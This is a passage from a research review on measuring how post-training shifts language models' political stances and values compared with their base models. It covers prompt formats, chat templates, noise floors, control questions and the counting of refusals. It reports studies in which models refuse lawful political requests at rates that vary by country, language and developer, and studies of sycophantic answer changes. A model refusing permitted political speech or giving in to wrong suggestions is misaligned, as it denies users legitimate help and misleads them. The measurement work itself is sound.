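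Ceron and colleagues provide some evidence about the political side of this for Olmo 3. They sorted samples of its training text into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the broad phase, 1.66 to 1 in the late phase and 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data. The late phase as a whole therefore skews left less than the SFT data does. But the late-phase ratio doesn't separate out the instruction data in that phase, which could change how the model answers questions even if it contained no politics.

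Most developers publish much less. Bladon and Bent suspect that the GLM 4 base model, which already had clear preferences between countries, had absorbed instruction-style data, but they could not check this. Instruction data also makes a base model better at answering surveys, so the base models with the most readable answers may be the ones furthest from pure pretraining. For OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, researchers can avoid this problem by adding an intermediate checkpoint from before the late phase.

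### Ways of prompting a base model

The simplest remedy is to end the prompt with a short cue, such as "Response:" or "Answer:", which makes an answer the natural continuation. Rozado's 2024 study used cues such as "I select the answer:". When Rozado repeated the test without them, the share of invalid replies from base models rose from 42% to 60%. That run also used a lower temperature and allowed longer replies, so removing the cues may not account for the whole increase. A cue produces more usable answers but doesn't ensure that they depend on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ended their prompts with "Answer:" and still found a strong preference for "A".

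Few-shot examples, which are questions with their answers, show the model the format and that the answer should depend on the question's content. If a base model with these examples can correctly answer new factual questions in the same format, a balanced answer to a contested question is less likely to be a failure at the task.

The examples can also skew the model's answers. The model may continue the pattern if most of them have "A" as the answer, or respond as a progressive would if they express progressive opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also note that reordering the examples can be enough to change a model's answer. Much of this can be avoided by using factual examples, spreading their correct answers evenly over the labels, and showing them in several orders. Both models in the pair need to see the same examples.

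Sentence completion removes the answer labels, so a preference for "A" cannot affect the result. It also suits a base model's training. The prompt might be "On immigration, the government should", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "admit more people" and "admit fewer people". Labat and colleagues describe a similar method, cloze prompting, which compares the probabilities of each full answer after the question, but did not test it.

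However, a phrase's probability also depends on its length and on how common its wording is. "Admit fewer people" may score low only because most writers say "reduce immigration". Researchers can partly correct for this by dividing the phrase's probability by its probability after an unrelated opening, or by using several wordings for each side. Completing text is also less natural for the post-trained model, so this method may measure the base model more accurately but the post-trained model less accurately.

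### Several baselines in place of one

Since each method has different faults, a study can measure the shift from several baselines and report the range. Suppose a base model's support for a policy is 0.52 with lettered options averaged over both orders, 0.60 with few-shot examples and 0.64 with sentence completion. If the post-trained model scores 0.80 with each method, the shift is between 0.16 and 0.28, and all three methods show it moving toward more support. If one baseline had been 0.90, the direction would be uncertain, because that method would show a shift toward less support.

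Ceron and colleagues combined many prompts for the same purpose. They used 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites, each in six versions, including paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. With 12 instructions and 30 samples per prompt, they collected 2,160 answers per statement. The negated and reversed versions matter most for a base model, because a model that agrees with every version will contradict itself and score close to zero.

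On eight policy issues, the Olmo 3 7B base model leaned the same way as its later checkpoints, mostly to the left. Its lean was weaker, though, and on two issues it was not statistically significant. The shared direction is evidence against the idea that base models are neutral. Ceron and colleagues attribute the weaker lean to base models' difficulty following prompts, even prompts written as text to continue. If they are right, the increase in lean after post-training overstates how much the model's preferences changed.

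Lerner and Yvon compared five pairs of base and post-trained models without asking them questions. They measured how well each model predicts texts from different political parties, using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Both base and post-trained models predicted the texts of nationalist and far-right parties less well than those of social democrats. On speeches from the European Parliament, the perplexities of the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.99 across parties. They conclude that this political imbalance comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it.

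Perplexity provides a baseline without labels, cues or parsing, and it works the same way for the base and post-trained models. In Gemma 3 4B, post-training made Portuguese parliamentary speeches much less predictable overall, but the gap between the far-right Chega and the Socialists changed only from 48 to 38 bits per text. However, perplexity measures how well a model predicts the way a party's members speak, not whether its answers agree with them. A model can predict a nationalist speech accurately and still produce arguments against it when a user asks for a view, so the ranking of parties by perplexity could stay the same even if the model's stance changed a lot.

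## How can the effect of training be separated from prompt format and chance?

Most comparisons of a base model with its post-trained version change the prompt format as well as the weights. The base model gets the question as plain text and the post-trained model gets it in a chat template, because people normally use them that way. If support for a policy is 0.50 from the base model and 0.80 from the post-trained model, the rise of 0.30 could come from the new weights, the template or a combination of the two. Some of it could also be chance, because a reworded question or a second batch of answers would have given slightly different figures.

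### What a chat template does without any training

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, kept the weights fixed and changed only the prompt format. They gave five post-trained models nine tasks, such as finishing stories, answering everyday questions and recommending books, once in the model's chat template and once as a bare instruction. For the story and question tasks, they drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts and scored how much those answers differed in meaning, with a score of 0 if they all meant the same thing. On ROCStory, a story-completion task, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Removing the template increased variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task.

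On three of the models and three of the tasks, they also tried two formats between the full template and the bare instruction. One replaced the template's special tokens with meaningless ones, and the other kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both gave less varied answers than the bare instruction, so the words "user" and "assistant" alone can be enough to bring out a model's assistant habits.

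None of these tasks involved a contested question, and a model could write more varied stories without giving more varied answers about immigration. If the effect does carry over to contested questions, then studies that gave the base and post-trained models different prompts have attributed to post-training some narrowing that the template caused.

A template can also reverse the direction of a shift. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave eight model pairs ten prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. A judge model recorded whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or a claim of experience, such as "I feel".

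| Share of answers with | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| a disclaimer | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| a claim of experience | 0.055 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Post-training nearly tripled the claims of experience when both models got plain text, but appeared to cut them by about four-fifths when each model got its usual format.

In other cases, prompt format changes the size of a measured shift but not its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ranking. In both formats and at every model size, the post-trained model agreed with the ranking more than its base model did. But for the 3B and 7B post-trained models, the average margin was much larger in the chat template than in plain text. Although a study of political direction could tolerate this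 difference, it would undermine a study of shift size, because the margin is what such a study measures.

### The two-by-two design

The remedy is to test both models in both formats. The table continues the invented example from the start of this section.

| Support for the policy | Plain text | Chat template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| Post-trained model | 0.62 | 0.80 | +0.18 |
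| Effect of training | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.10 (interaction) |

The usual comparison goes from 0.50 to 0.80. Of that 0.30, training adds 0.12 without any template, and the template adds 0.08 without any post-training. The remaining 0.10 is the interaction, which appears only when the post-trained weights and the template come together:

interaction = 0.80 − 0.62 − 0.58 + 0.50 = 0.10

Whether to count the interaction as an effect of training depends on the purpose of the study. Users nearly always use the model with its template, and the template means little to a model until training gives it a meaning. These are good reasons to add the interaction to the training effect and report 0.22, the difference between the models when both get the template. A study of whether the answers changed in general, and not only in the assistant role, would report 0.12. Splitting the interaction evenly gives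 0.17 for training and 0.13 for format, but neither figure is a difference between two of the tested conditions.

The interaction's share of the total also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the three parts are 0.49, 0.32 and 0.57, and the interaction is the last of these, so it makes up 41% of the total instead of a third.

The parts of a change in a support rate add up to the total because they have signs, whereas distances do not. In Maczan's data, training raised claims of experience by 0.095 and the template then lowered them by 0.14, for a net change of −0.045. The total variation distance for the whole change is 0.045, which is smaller than the distance for either step. Researchers can split the signed change in each answer's probability into training, format and interaction effects, but they should report the distance for each comparison separately.

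*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models with both plain text and the chat template. The models predicted about 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other repeated games. When each model got its usual format, the base model predicted better in 9.7 comparisons for every one that the post-trained model won. The ratio was 5.0 when both got plain text and 5.3 when both got the template. The base models' advantage therefore comes mainly from the weights, but comparing the models in their usual formats nearly doubled the ratio. These ratios count wins and don't measure the size of the shifts. They also may not cover exactly the same pairs, because a pair was excluded if either model put too little probability on the answer words.

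The template matters much less for some behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give up a correct factual answer when someone suggests a wrong one. It ran 13 checkpoints from five model lineages in both formats. The template neither created nor removed the behaviour, though it accounted for part of the extra confidence of two post-trained models.

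At the other extreme, the template can produce nearly the whole gap. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes an edit to a model's internal state that makes it pick out a chosen fact from its prompt. In plain text, the edit worked about as well on Qwen's base models as on their post-trained versions. On the post-trained Qwen2.5 3B, it worked in 72.2% of cases with plain text and in 48.0% with the template. A researcher who tested each model only in its usual format would have attributed the drop to post-training. Researchers can't know in advance which of these cases a set of contested questions will resemble.

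### Neither model is at ease in all four cells

The design assumes that both models can do the task in both formats, which is often false. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made the Qwen3 1.7B base model produce gibberish. Yao and colleagues had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of part of their study because it stopped answering with a letter once a conversation reached its second message.

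A base model that fails in the template distorts the interaction as well as the format effect. Suppose the base model in the example would have supported the policy at a rate of 0.58 in the template, but it can't process the markers, so it picks at random and its rate is 0.50. The format effect then falls from 0.08 to 0 and the interaction rises from 0.10 to 0.18, although the post-trained model hasn't changed.

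Shapira and colleagues reduced this problem by ending every prompt with the opening of a structured record, so that the natural next token was a decision. With a looser ending, the base models' probability on the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%. Some base models fail even with plain-text prompts. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, and its post-trained version answered "yes" to only 66. Changing the format would make such a comparison useful only if it also made the models' answers depend on the content of the questions.

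Plain text creates the opposite problem for the post-trained model, because it removes the cues the model was trained with. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on instructions in a chat template. On school mathematics, the trained model scored 39% with the template and 24% without it, while the base model scored 26%. On a test of following exact instructions, the trained model scored 31% with the template and 16% without it, while the base model scored 18%. Without the template, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model on both tests. A plain-text comparison can therefore miss much of what post-training does in normal use.

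They also trained the same base model on the same instructions without a template. On ROCStory, this version's answers to bare prompts scored 0.40 for variety. The template-trained model scored 0.36 in its template and 0.47 on bare prompts. So on this task, much of the extra variety seems to come from prompting a model in a format it wasn't trained on, and less from the absence of special tokens. The pattern didn't hold for everyday questions, where the version trained without a template gave the most varied answers of the three setups.

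*LLM DNA* (2025) recommends dropping the chat template as the fairer way to compare chat models with base models, because doing so made it 1–3% more accurate at detecting which models are related. But a post-trained model may simply behave more like its base model without the template, which would make the two easier to identify as related and the effect of training harder to see. If a study can run only one comparison, giving both models the same plain text is the safer choice for the base model, though the measured shift will probably be too small.

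### Choosing an option and writing an answer

Prompt format also includes the form of the reply. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave substantively different answers to a popular political test when the prompt didn't force them to pick an option. The answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice, and changed again when the models wrote freely.

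Newer models can still express different stances when the answer format changes. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models about ten political topics, both on a five-point scale and in open text. For seven open-weight models, the chosen and written stances fell on the same side in 70.6% of matched cases, with a correlation of 0.58.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, found less agreement between multiple-choice and written answers when Gemma 3 12B responded to politicians' social media posts. They kept only posts on which at least four of five multiple-choice prompts gave the same stance. That stance matched the model's written reply to the politician in 59.8% of cases and its comment when sharing the post in 55.4%. Errors by the judge model explain little of the disagreement. Two people examined 90 answers from cases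 of disagreement and found three wrong labels, but 22 answers that expressed a stance only weakly or with qualifications.

Reasoning before answering can also change a model's measured position. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, scored models on a political test with two axes from −10 to +10. When the models wrote an ordinary reply before choosing an option, their average position moved by 0.65 points on the economic axis and 0.72 on the social axis, and chance could explain both shifts. When Qwen 3 models reasoned at length first, their positions differed from those they chose directly by 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, so these figures are rough.

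All of these results come from post-trained models. If switching from multiple choice to free writing changes the post-trained model's stance by a different amount than its base model's, studies using the two formats will find different shifts for the same pair of models. Both findings can be correct, so a result from one format can't replace a result from the other.

In studies that read the probability of each answer letter without letting the model write, answer coverage can be low for a post-trained model too, because it may begin its reply with "I" or "Sure" instead of a letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities poorly matched the written answers of instruction-tuned models, especially where a sensitive topic made refusal likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B Chat in which the most probable letter differs from the written answer.

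Careful prompting can remove most of this mismatch. Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter and placed "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply. The letter the model wrote then matched the most probable one in at least 98.5% of cases for nearly every checkpoint, format and dataset. The main exception was Mistral's base model, which wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases on some datasets. The questions were factual, so the match could be worse on contested ones. A match between the most probable letter and the written one also doesn't show whether the model would take the same side in a free answer of three paragraphs.

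### How far answers move when nothing has changed

Two paraphrases of a question, put to the same model, rarely give identical answers. The distance between them is a noise floor, and a shift between two models means little unless it is clearly larger. The floor has two sources: the model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, and they vary with the wording of the prompt. Debevc and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity:

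total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the averages between prompts

Suppose a model supports a policy at a rate of 0.40 under one wording and 0.80 under another. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), so the variance within each wording averages 0.20. The variance between wordings is 0.04, which brings the total to 0.24. If the researcher always takes the model's most likely answer, the model opposes the policy every time under the first wording and supports it every time under the second. Repeated answers to the same wording then always agree, but the variance between wordings rises to 0.25. Debevc and colleagues observed this in real models and warn that always taking the most likely answer hides uncertainty in the dependence on wording. A noise floor estimated only from repeated runs can therefore be close to zero even if the model changes its answer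 whenever the question is rephrased.

The paraphrases have to be politically neutral. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced terms such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" while asking the same question, and this changed which side the open-weight models took in 16.9% of pairs. The models were responding to politically loaded wording, so counting those changes as noise would set the noise floor too high.

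The floor should also be measured separately for each model, since post-training can make answers more or less stable. Osman and colleagues measured how often five multiple-choice prompts produced the same stance. After post-training, agreement rose from 56.9% to 61.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 60.8% to 49.5% for Gemma 3 12B. Most of Gemma's fall came from neutral answers. When they left out neutral and unsure answers, agreement was about 68% for both the base and post-trained versions of Gemma.

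A fair test needs as much noise in the comparison within a model as in the comparison between models. One way to arrange this is to write ten paraphrases of each question and divide them into two sets of five, A and B. The base model's floor is the distance between its average answers to A and to B, and the post-trained model's floor is calculated the same way. The shift is the average of two distances, one between the base model's answers to A and the post-trained model's answers to B, and the other with the sets swapped. Each distance compares five paraphrases with five others. If each also uses the same number of sampled answers, the floor includes the upward bias that small samples cause.

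With noise floors of 0.10 and 0.06, a shift of 0.31 is well above both, while a shift of 0.12 would be barely distinguishable from the effect of a change in wording. Reporting the floor beside the shift is better than subtracting it, because chance mainly inflates small distances and subtraction would understate the largest shifts.

### Questions that nobody argues about

A shift above the noise floor is a real effect of training, but it may have nothing to do with values. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained four instruction-tuned models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, then gave them the test with ten different prompts. Neutral text changed the models' social scores significantly in 15 of 16 cases, and political text in 13. On the economic axis, each kind of text changed scores significantly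 in 11 of 16 cases. Training on almost any text therefore seems able to move a political score. Post-training also makes models heavily favour one answer when they pick an arbitrary number, so some of the shift on a contested question is probably a general tendency to favour one answer.

Control questions measure that general effect. Both models get them in the same format and by the same procedure as the contested questions, but informed people don't have value-based disagreements about them. Some can have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, such as whether hospitals should keep their equipment clean. Others can ask for an arbitrary choice, such as whether to paint a door blue or green. If the average shift is 0.31 on contested questions and 0.19 on controls, only the excess of 0.12 is specific to contested questions.

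Subtracting the shift on control questions is fair only if the model's answers to them could have shifted as much as its answers to the contested questions. If the base model already gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on a control question, it can hardly become more certain, and a set of such controls would make the contested questions look unusually affected by training. The controls should therefore have the same number of options as the contested questions and a similar entropy in the base model. Arbitrary choices make useful controls because base models often spread their answers widely on them.

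Control statements also help in interpreting the direction of a shift, because some models agree with nearly anything. DictaLM 2.0, for example, never consistently opposed the posts of any political bloc in the five countries for which Osman and colleagues report results. If post-training raises agreement with control statements by 0.06, only 0.04 of a 0.10 rise in support for a policy is specific to that policy. Negated and reversed statements, like those of Ceron and colleagues, provide a second check.

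Maczan's experiment included a similar control of ten factual prompts, such as a request to explain a combustion engine. Self-reference in the answers, scored from 0 to 2, averaged below 0.01 in all three conditions, so the increase on the other prompts wasn't a general change in how the models write. A study that measures how concentrated answers are on contested questions is unlikely to find a control shift so close to zero.

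Even a well-measured excess doesn't reflect value change alone. The controls remove only the effects that training has on all questions, so if post-training taught a model to be especially cautious or even-handed on political topics, the excess would include that too.

### Intervals that respect topics

A confidence interval shows how much the average shift might differ with another set of questions. This uncertainty remains even when the probabilities are exact, because a hundred questions are only a sample of those one could have asked. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) estimated this uncertainty by redrawing the questions of a political test at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the result each time. The paper compared prompt languages, but the method works equally well for comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

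Redrawing single questions treats each one as independent evidence, but a model that has moved on one immigration question has probably moved on the others. With ten questions per topic and a correlation of 0.3 between questions within a topic, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7. A hundred questions on ten topics then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval should be almost twice as wide. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that all 40 of their framing effects were significant in ordinary paired tests, and 38 remained so when the tests grouped the data by topic.

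The simplest way to account for the grouping of questions by topic is to reduce each topic to a single number, its excess shift, which is the average shift on its contested questions minus the average shift on its controls. Suppose the excess shifts for ten topics have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√10, or 0.032. With only ten topics, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, from 0.05 to 0.19. Adding topics would narrow this interval much more than adding paraphrases or more questions on the same topics, which would barely change it.

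The interval should be around the excess, not the raw distance, because an interval around the raw distance will nearly always lie above zero even when the two models don't differ.

### A protocol for one model pair

The steps below assume a pair with public weights and questions with two options. The numbers are reasonable starting points and not fixed rules.

1. Record the exact files of both models, and confirm that the post-trained model came from this base model.
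2. Write ten contested questions on each of ten topics, with five matched controls per topic. For about half the questions, make agreement the left-wing answer. Write ten neutral paraphrases of every question and divide them into sets A and B.
3. Prepare each prompt as plain text and in the chat template, with the same wording. End both with a cue such as "Answer:", which in the chat version opens the assistant's reply. Leave out the system message, and check that the template doesn't insert one by itself.
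4. Put 50 easy factual questions to both models in both formats. If a model mostly fails them in one format, or its answer coverage is low there, exclude that cell before looking at any contested answers. Adding the same worked examples to every prompt may bring the cell back.
5. Write down the distance measure, the exclusion rules and the expected results. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered a prediction that framing effects would be larger in open text, and for changes of terminology the reverse was true in nine of ten models. A prediction made afterwards could not have failed in that way.
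6. Read the probabilities of the answer labels in each remaining cell, with the options in both orders. For 150 questions and four cells, this takes 12,000 passes through the models.
7. Let the models write ten answers to each paraphrase at a temperature of 1, with the same length limit. Four cells give 60,000 answers. Label their stances with a judge model whose error rates people have checked separately for each model, and keep refusals as a category of their own.
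8. For each question, compute the distance between the two models with the format held fixed, and each model's noise floor. Do this separately for the label probabilities and the written answers.
9. Average the distances within each topic and subtract the average for that topic's controls. Use the ten results for the overall excess and its interval.
10. Fill in the two-by-two table of support rates, and report the training effect in each format, the template effect and the interaction. Add the shift between the models in their usual formats, because most published figures are of that kind.

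## How should refusals and neutral answers be counted?

Asked whether the country should reduce immigration, a post-trained model often takes no side. It can do this in several ways, as these invented replies show:

| Type | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't give an opinion on that." |
| Deflection | "Immigration rules decide who may enter and settle in a country." |
| Balanced survey of views | "Supporters of a cut point to housing costs. Opponents point to labour shortages." |
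| Stated neutral position | "The present level is about right." |

A judge model that can choose only support, neutral or oppose would probably label all four replies neutral. If one checkpoint surveyed both sides in 80% of its answers and the next refused in 80%, the measured shift could then be zero, although users would notice the change.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) treat refusal, deflection (which they call avoidance) and the balanced survey as ways of approximating neutrality, each with its own drawbacks. A refusal is easy to recognise but gives the user no information. A deflection gives some information, but it can confuse people and may still lean to one side. For example, if someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, the reply can look like approval of that share. A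 survey is more informative, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

A stated neutral position is a stance. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are political views too. Someone who answers "the present level is about right" rejects both a cut and an increase, so that answer belongs on the same scale as support and opposition. A balanced survey of the arguments on both sides is more plausibly neutral, at least by the standard of *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which is high and equal approval from people on both sides. Answers of this kind most often scored highest in that paper.

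It's safest to give each type of reply its own label, because researchers can merge labels later but can't split them without rereading the answers. Some replies will still be hard to label. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes a grey zone of partial refusals between full compliance and full refusal.

How a study defines a refusal can change the refusal rate it reports. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in 2026. The study asked ten commercial models for yes-or-no opinions on governments and leaders. It counted a reply that weighed both sides without saying yes or no as a refusal, because the model had not done what the prompt asked, and it reported that the models refused 41% of the requests. A study with a separate label for balanced replies would report a lower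 rate from the same data.

### Recognising a refusal

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, sort refusals by how they seem to arise. Some are error messages with no reply, some are canned texts that recur across many different prompts, and the rest are classed as generated by the model. They assume that errors and canned texts come from filters around the model, and that only generated refusals come from fine-tuning. Researchers who run public weights on their own machines avoid such filters, which is another advantage of open model pairs.

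Searching responses for a list of phrases such as "I can't assist" finds generated refusals only if their wording is predictable. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 unexplained refusals from GPT-4o were identical, but newer models give reasons and vary their wording. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) needed an almost entirely new list when they moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

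Phrase lists also miss non-answers that look cooperative. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead wrote that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Their refusal count excludes such replies. A judge model can catch more of them if people check its labels separately for each model in the pair, as they should for stance labels.

### When a base model doesn't answer

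When a base model gives no usable answer, it has usually continued the text in some other way, not refused the question. The base models Rozado tested gave more invalid replies when the prompts lacked an answer cue, which suggests that these replies came from difficulty with the task rather than avoidance of political topics.

Control questions help to show whether a model fails to answer because of the subject. If the base model fails to answer questions about the colour of a door as often as questions about immigration, the subject isn't the cause. If the post-trained model readily picks a colour but won't answer on immigration, it is responding to the subject.

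Putting refusals and unusable replies under a single "no answer" label can hide a large change. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 30% of its replies, opposes it in 30% and writes something unusable in 40%. The post-trained model also supports and opposes the policy in 30% each, but refuses in the other 40%. The total variation distance between the two models' replies is 0 with a single label and 0.40 with separate labels. The 0.40 is a real difference in output, though part of it is there only because the post-trained model is better at answering.

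Some base models explicitly refuse requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that base checkpoints refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests for Qwen, 47.5% for LLaMA and 29.5% for Ministral. These rates are for harmful requests, and a base model that refuses those may still answer a contested question about taxes. Developers can also train models to refuse during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a pretraining dataset of dialogues containing refusals of harmful requests and the reasons for them. Base model outputs therefore need separate labels for refusals and unusable text.

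### One example, several shifts

Suppose that a model pair gives these answers on a policy:

| | Support | Oppose | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Post-trained model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Change | −0.19 | −0.39 | +0.58 |

If refusal counts as a category, the total variation distance is (0.19 + 0.39 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.58. If we exclude refusals and rescale the remaining answers to add up to 1, the base model splits 0.50 to 0.50 and the post-trained model 0.75 to 0.25, so the distance is 0.25. The direction of the shift also depends on the method, since support fell by 0.19 as a share of all replies but rose by 0.25 as a share of the answers that took a side.

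Neither calculation shows which answers the model would have given had it not refused. Support would stay at 0.30 if every refusal became opposition and rise to 0.90 if every refusal became support. The base model refuses so rarely that its range is only 0.49 to 0.51. Post-training could therefore have changed underlying support by anything from −0.21 to +0.41.

The rescaled figure of 0.75 assumes that the refused cases would have split three to one, as the answered ones did. That may well be wrong, because a model might refuse mainly when it would otherwise have opposed the policy. Fisher and colleagues warn that such one-sided refusals can bias a system as a whole. If the model would have supported the policy in fewer than a third of the refused cases, it would oppose the policy more often than support it overall.

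Forcing the model to choose would narrow the range, but Röttger and colleagues found that this changes the answers, so the result would describe how the model answers when it can't decline. Refusals also shrink the sample. Only about 40 of 100 replies from this post-trained model take a side, which raises the standard error of the 0.75 to 0.07, from 0.04 if all 100 did. A refusal rate of 95% would leave about five usable answers.

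### Two figures or one?

A study should report the refusal shift (+0.58) and the stance shift among answered cases (0.25) separately, along with the range for support. When support and opposition both fall, the combined total variation distance equals the rise in refusals, so in this example it contains no information about stance. It would still be 0.58 if the post-trained model had split its answers evenly, with 0.20 for each side, or if it had 0.39 for support and 0.01 for opposition.

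KL divergence responds only weakly to the stance change here. The total divergence from the base model is 1.73 nats, of which 1.68 come from the higher refusal rate. When only answers are compared, the divergence is 0.13 nats, but this adds only 0.05 to the total because the post-trained model answers 40% of the time.

There is still a good case for a single combined figure. It requires no guess about what a model would have said if it had not refused, and it counts a refusal as one of the possible results a user can get. Someone who asked the base model about this policy had a 49% chance of reading an argument against it, compared with 10% for the post-trained model. The combined distance is also defined when a model refuses every time, whereas the stance shift is not.

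Averages over answered cases have a further weakness, because models and questions with few refusals supply most of the data. The Oversight Board notes this problem in its own results on how favourably models judged governments. So the combined figure is useful for comparing how much replies changed across many model pairs, but it doesn't measure stance.

### How refusals affect a ranking of values

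Refusals can also dominate a measure meant to describe values. A 2026 study of Olmo 3 7B Instruct ranked 265 values in the base model and after SFT for long reasoning, SFT for direct answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. It used 43,960 queries, each implicitly requiring the model to choose between two values.

Each query came with 14 sample responses written by Claude Opus 4, covering positions from strongly against a value (0) to strongly for it (6) for each of the two values. A judge model used these samples to place Olmo's response on both scales, and the value with the higher position won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of paired contests into scores:

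P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of the two values. A value whose score is 1 higher than another's should win about 73% of their contests.

The rankings changed most during SFT for direct answers and during DPO. They changed less during SFT for reasoning and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only checkable answers. The base model ranked safety-related values low, as expected of a model that continues a harmful request. SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples, moved Olmo towards values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma. DPO then moved it partway back, towards values such as luxury and sexual freedom, and the final model did not rank safety highly. The researchers themselves drew the line between safety-related and other values when interpreting the rankings.

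For some values, the sample response that most favours the value is usually a refusal. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by declining the request. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample responses that were refusals, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 frontier models. Many of the correlations were strong. Refusal-related values ranked high for Claude models and low for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of a model's profile across 265 values may therefore reflect how readily it refuses. When refusals become rarer during DPO, many values can fall in the ranking together, and these falls should not be counted as separate changes.

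To remove this effect, the researchers wrote new queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with sample responses that contained no refusals. The changes in value rankings still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. The researchers conclude that a general tendency towards or away from safety still links the values. So reporting the two shifts as separate figures doesn't make them independent, since a model that has become more cautious may both refuse more and answer differently when it does answer.

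The study mainly aimed to predict such changes from the training data. Its predictions were mostly better than chance, but only sometimes better than those based on refusal scores alone. The direction of the data could also be misleading. In one preference dataset, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but training on it made Olmo less safe because even the chosen answers were less safe than what Olmo would have written itself.

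### Refusal rates on political topics

Whether a model refuses a request can depend more on the subject than on the task. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests about lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four models from Chinese developers refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those in an invented place. Four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, so sensitivity to China isn't confined to Chinese developers. The Chinese models also refused more often when the user wanted to organise people (60%) than when the user only wanted to express an opinion (33%). Organising in support of the government also raised refusals.

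The Oversight Board also found that refusal rates differed by the country a request was about, but only for some kinds of request. The ten models it tested refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and satirical poems about countries with permissive speech laws, and 34% for countries with restrictive ones. When asked for opinions on the same governments and leaders, they refused 41% of the time for both groups. Llama 4 Maverick almost never refused to give an opinion, but it refused 30% of the requests for critical material about restrictive countries. A single "political refusal rate" for a model would hide these differences between countries and types of request.

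Language affects both how and how often models avoid answering. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers in Chinese and 2% in English, often by pointing the user to official channels. When only explicit refusals were counted, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries looked much smaller in Chinese than in English. Including deflections widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

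Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe political figures in six languages and found no simple rule for when they refused. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese. Some of these replies said only that the model had no information about the person, which may have been true.

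Refusal rates on sensitive subjects can differ greatly between developers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36%, ChatGLM 10% and GPT-4o none. The gaps were much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, and switching between Chinese and English mattered less than who had made the model. Counting only refusals would miss other differences, such as false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

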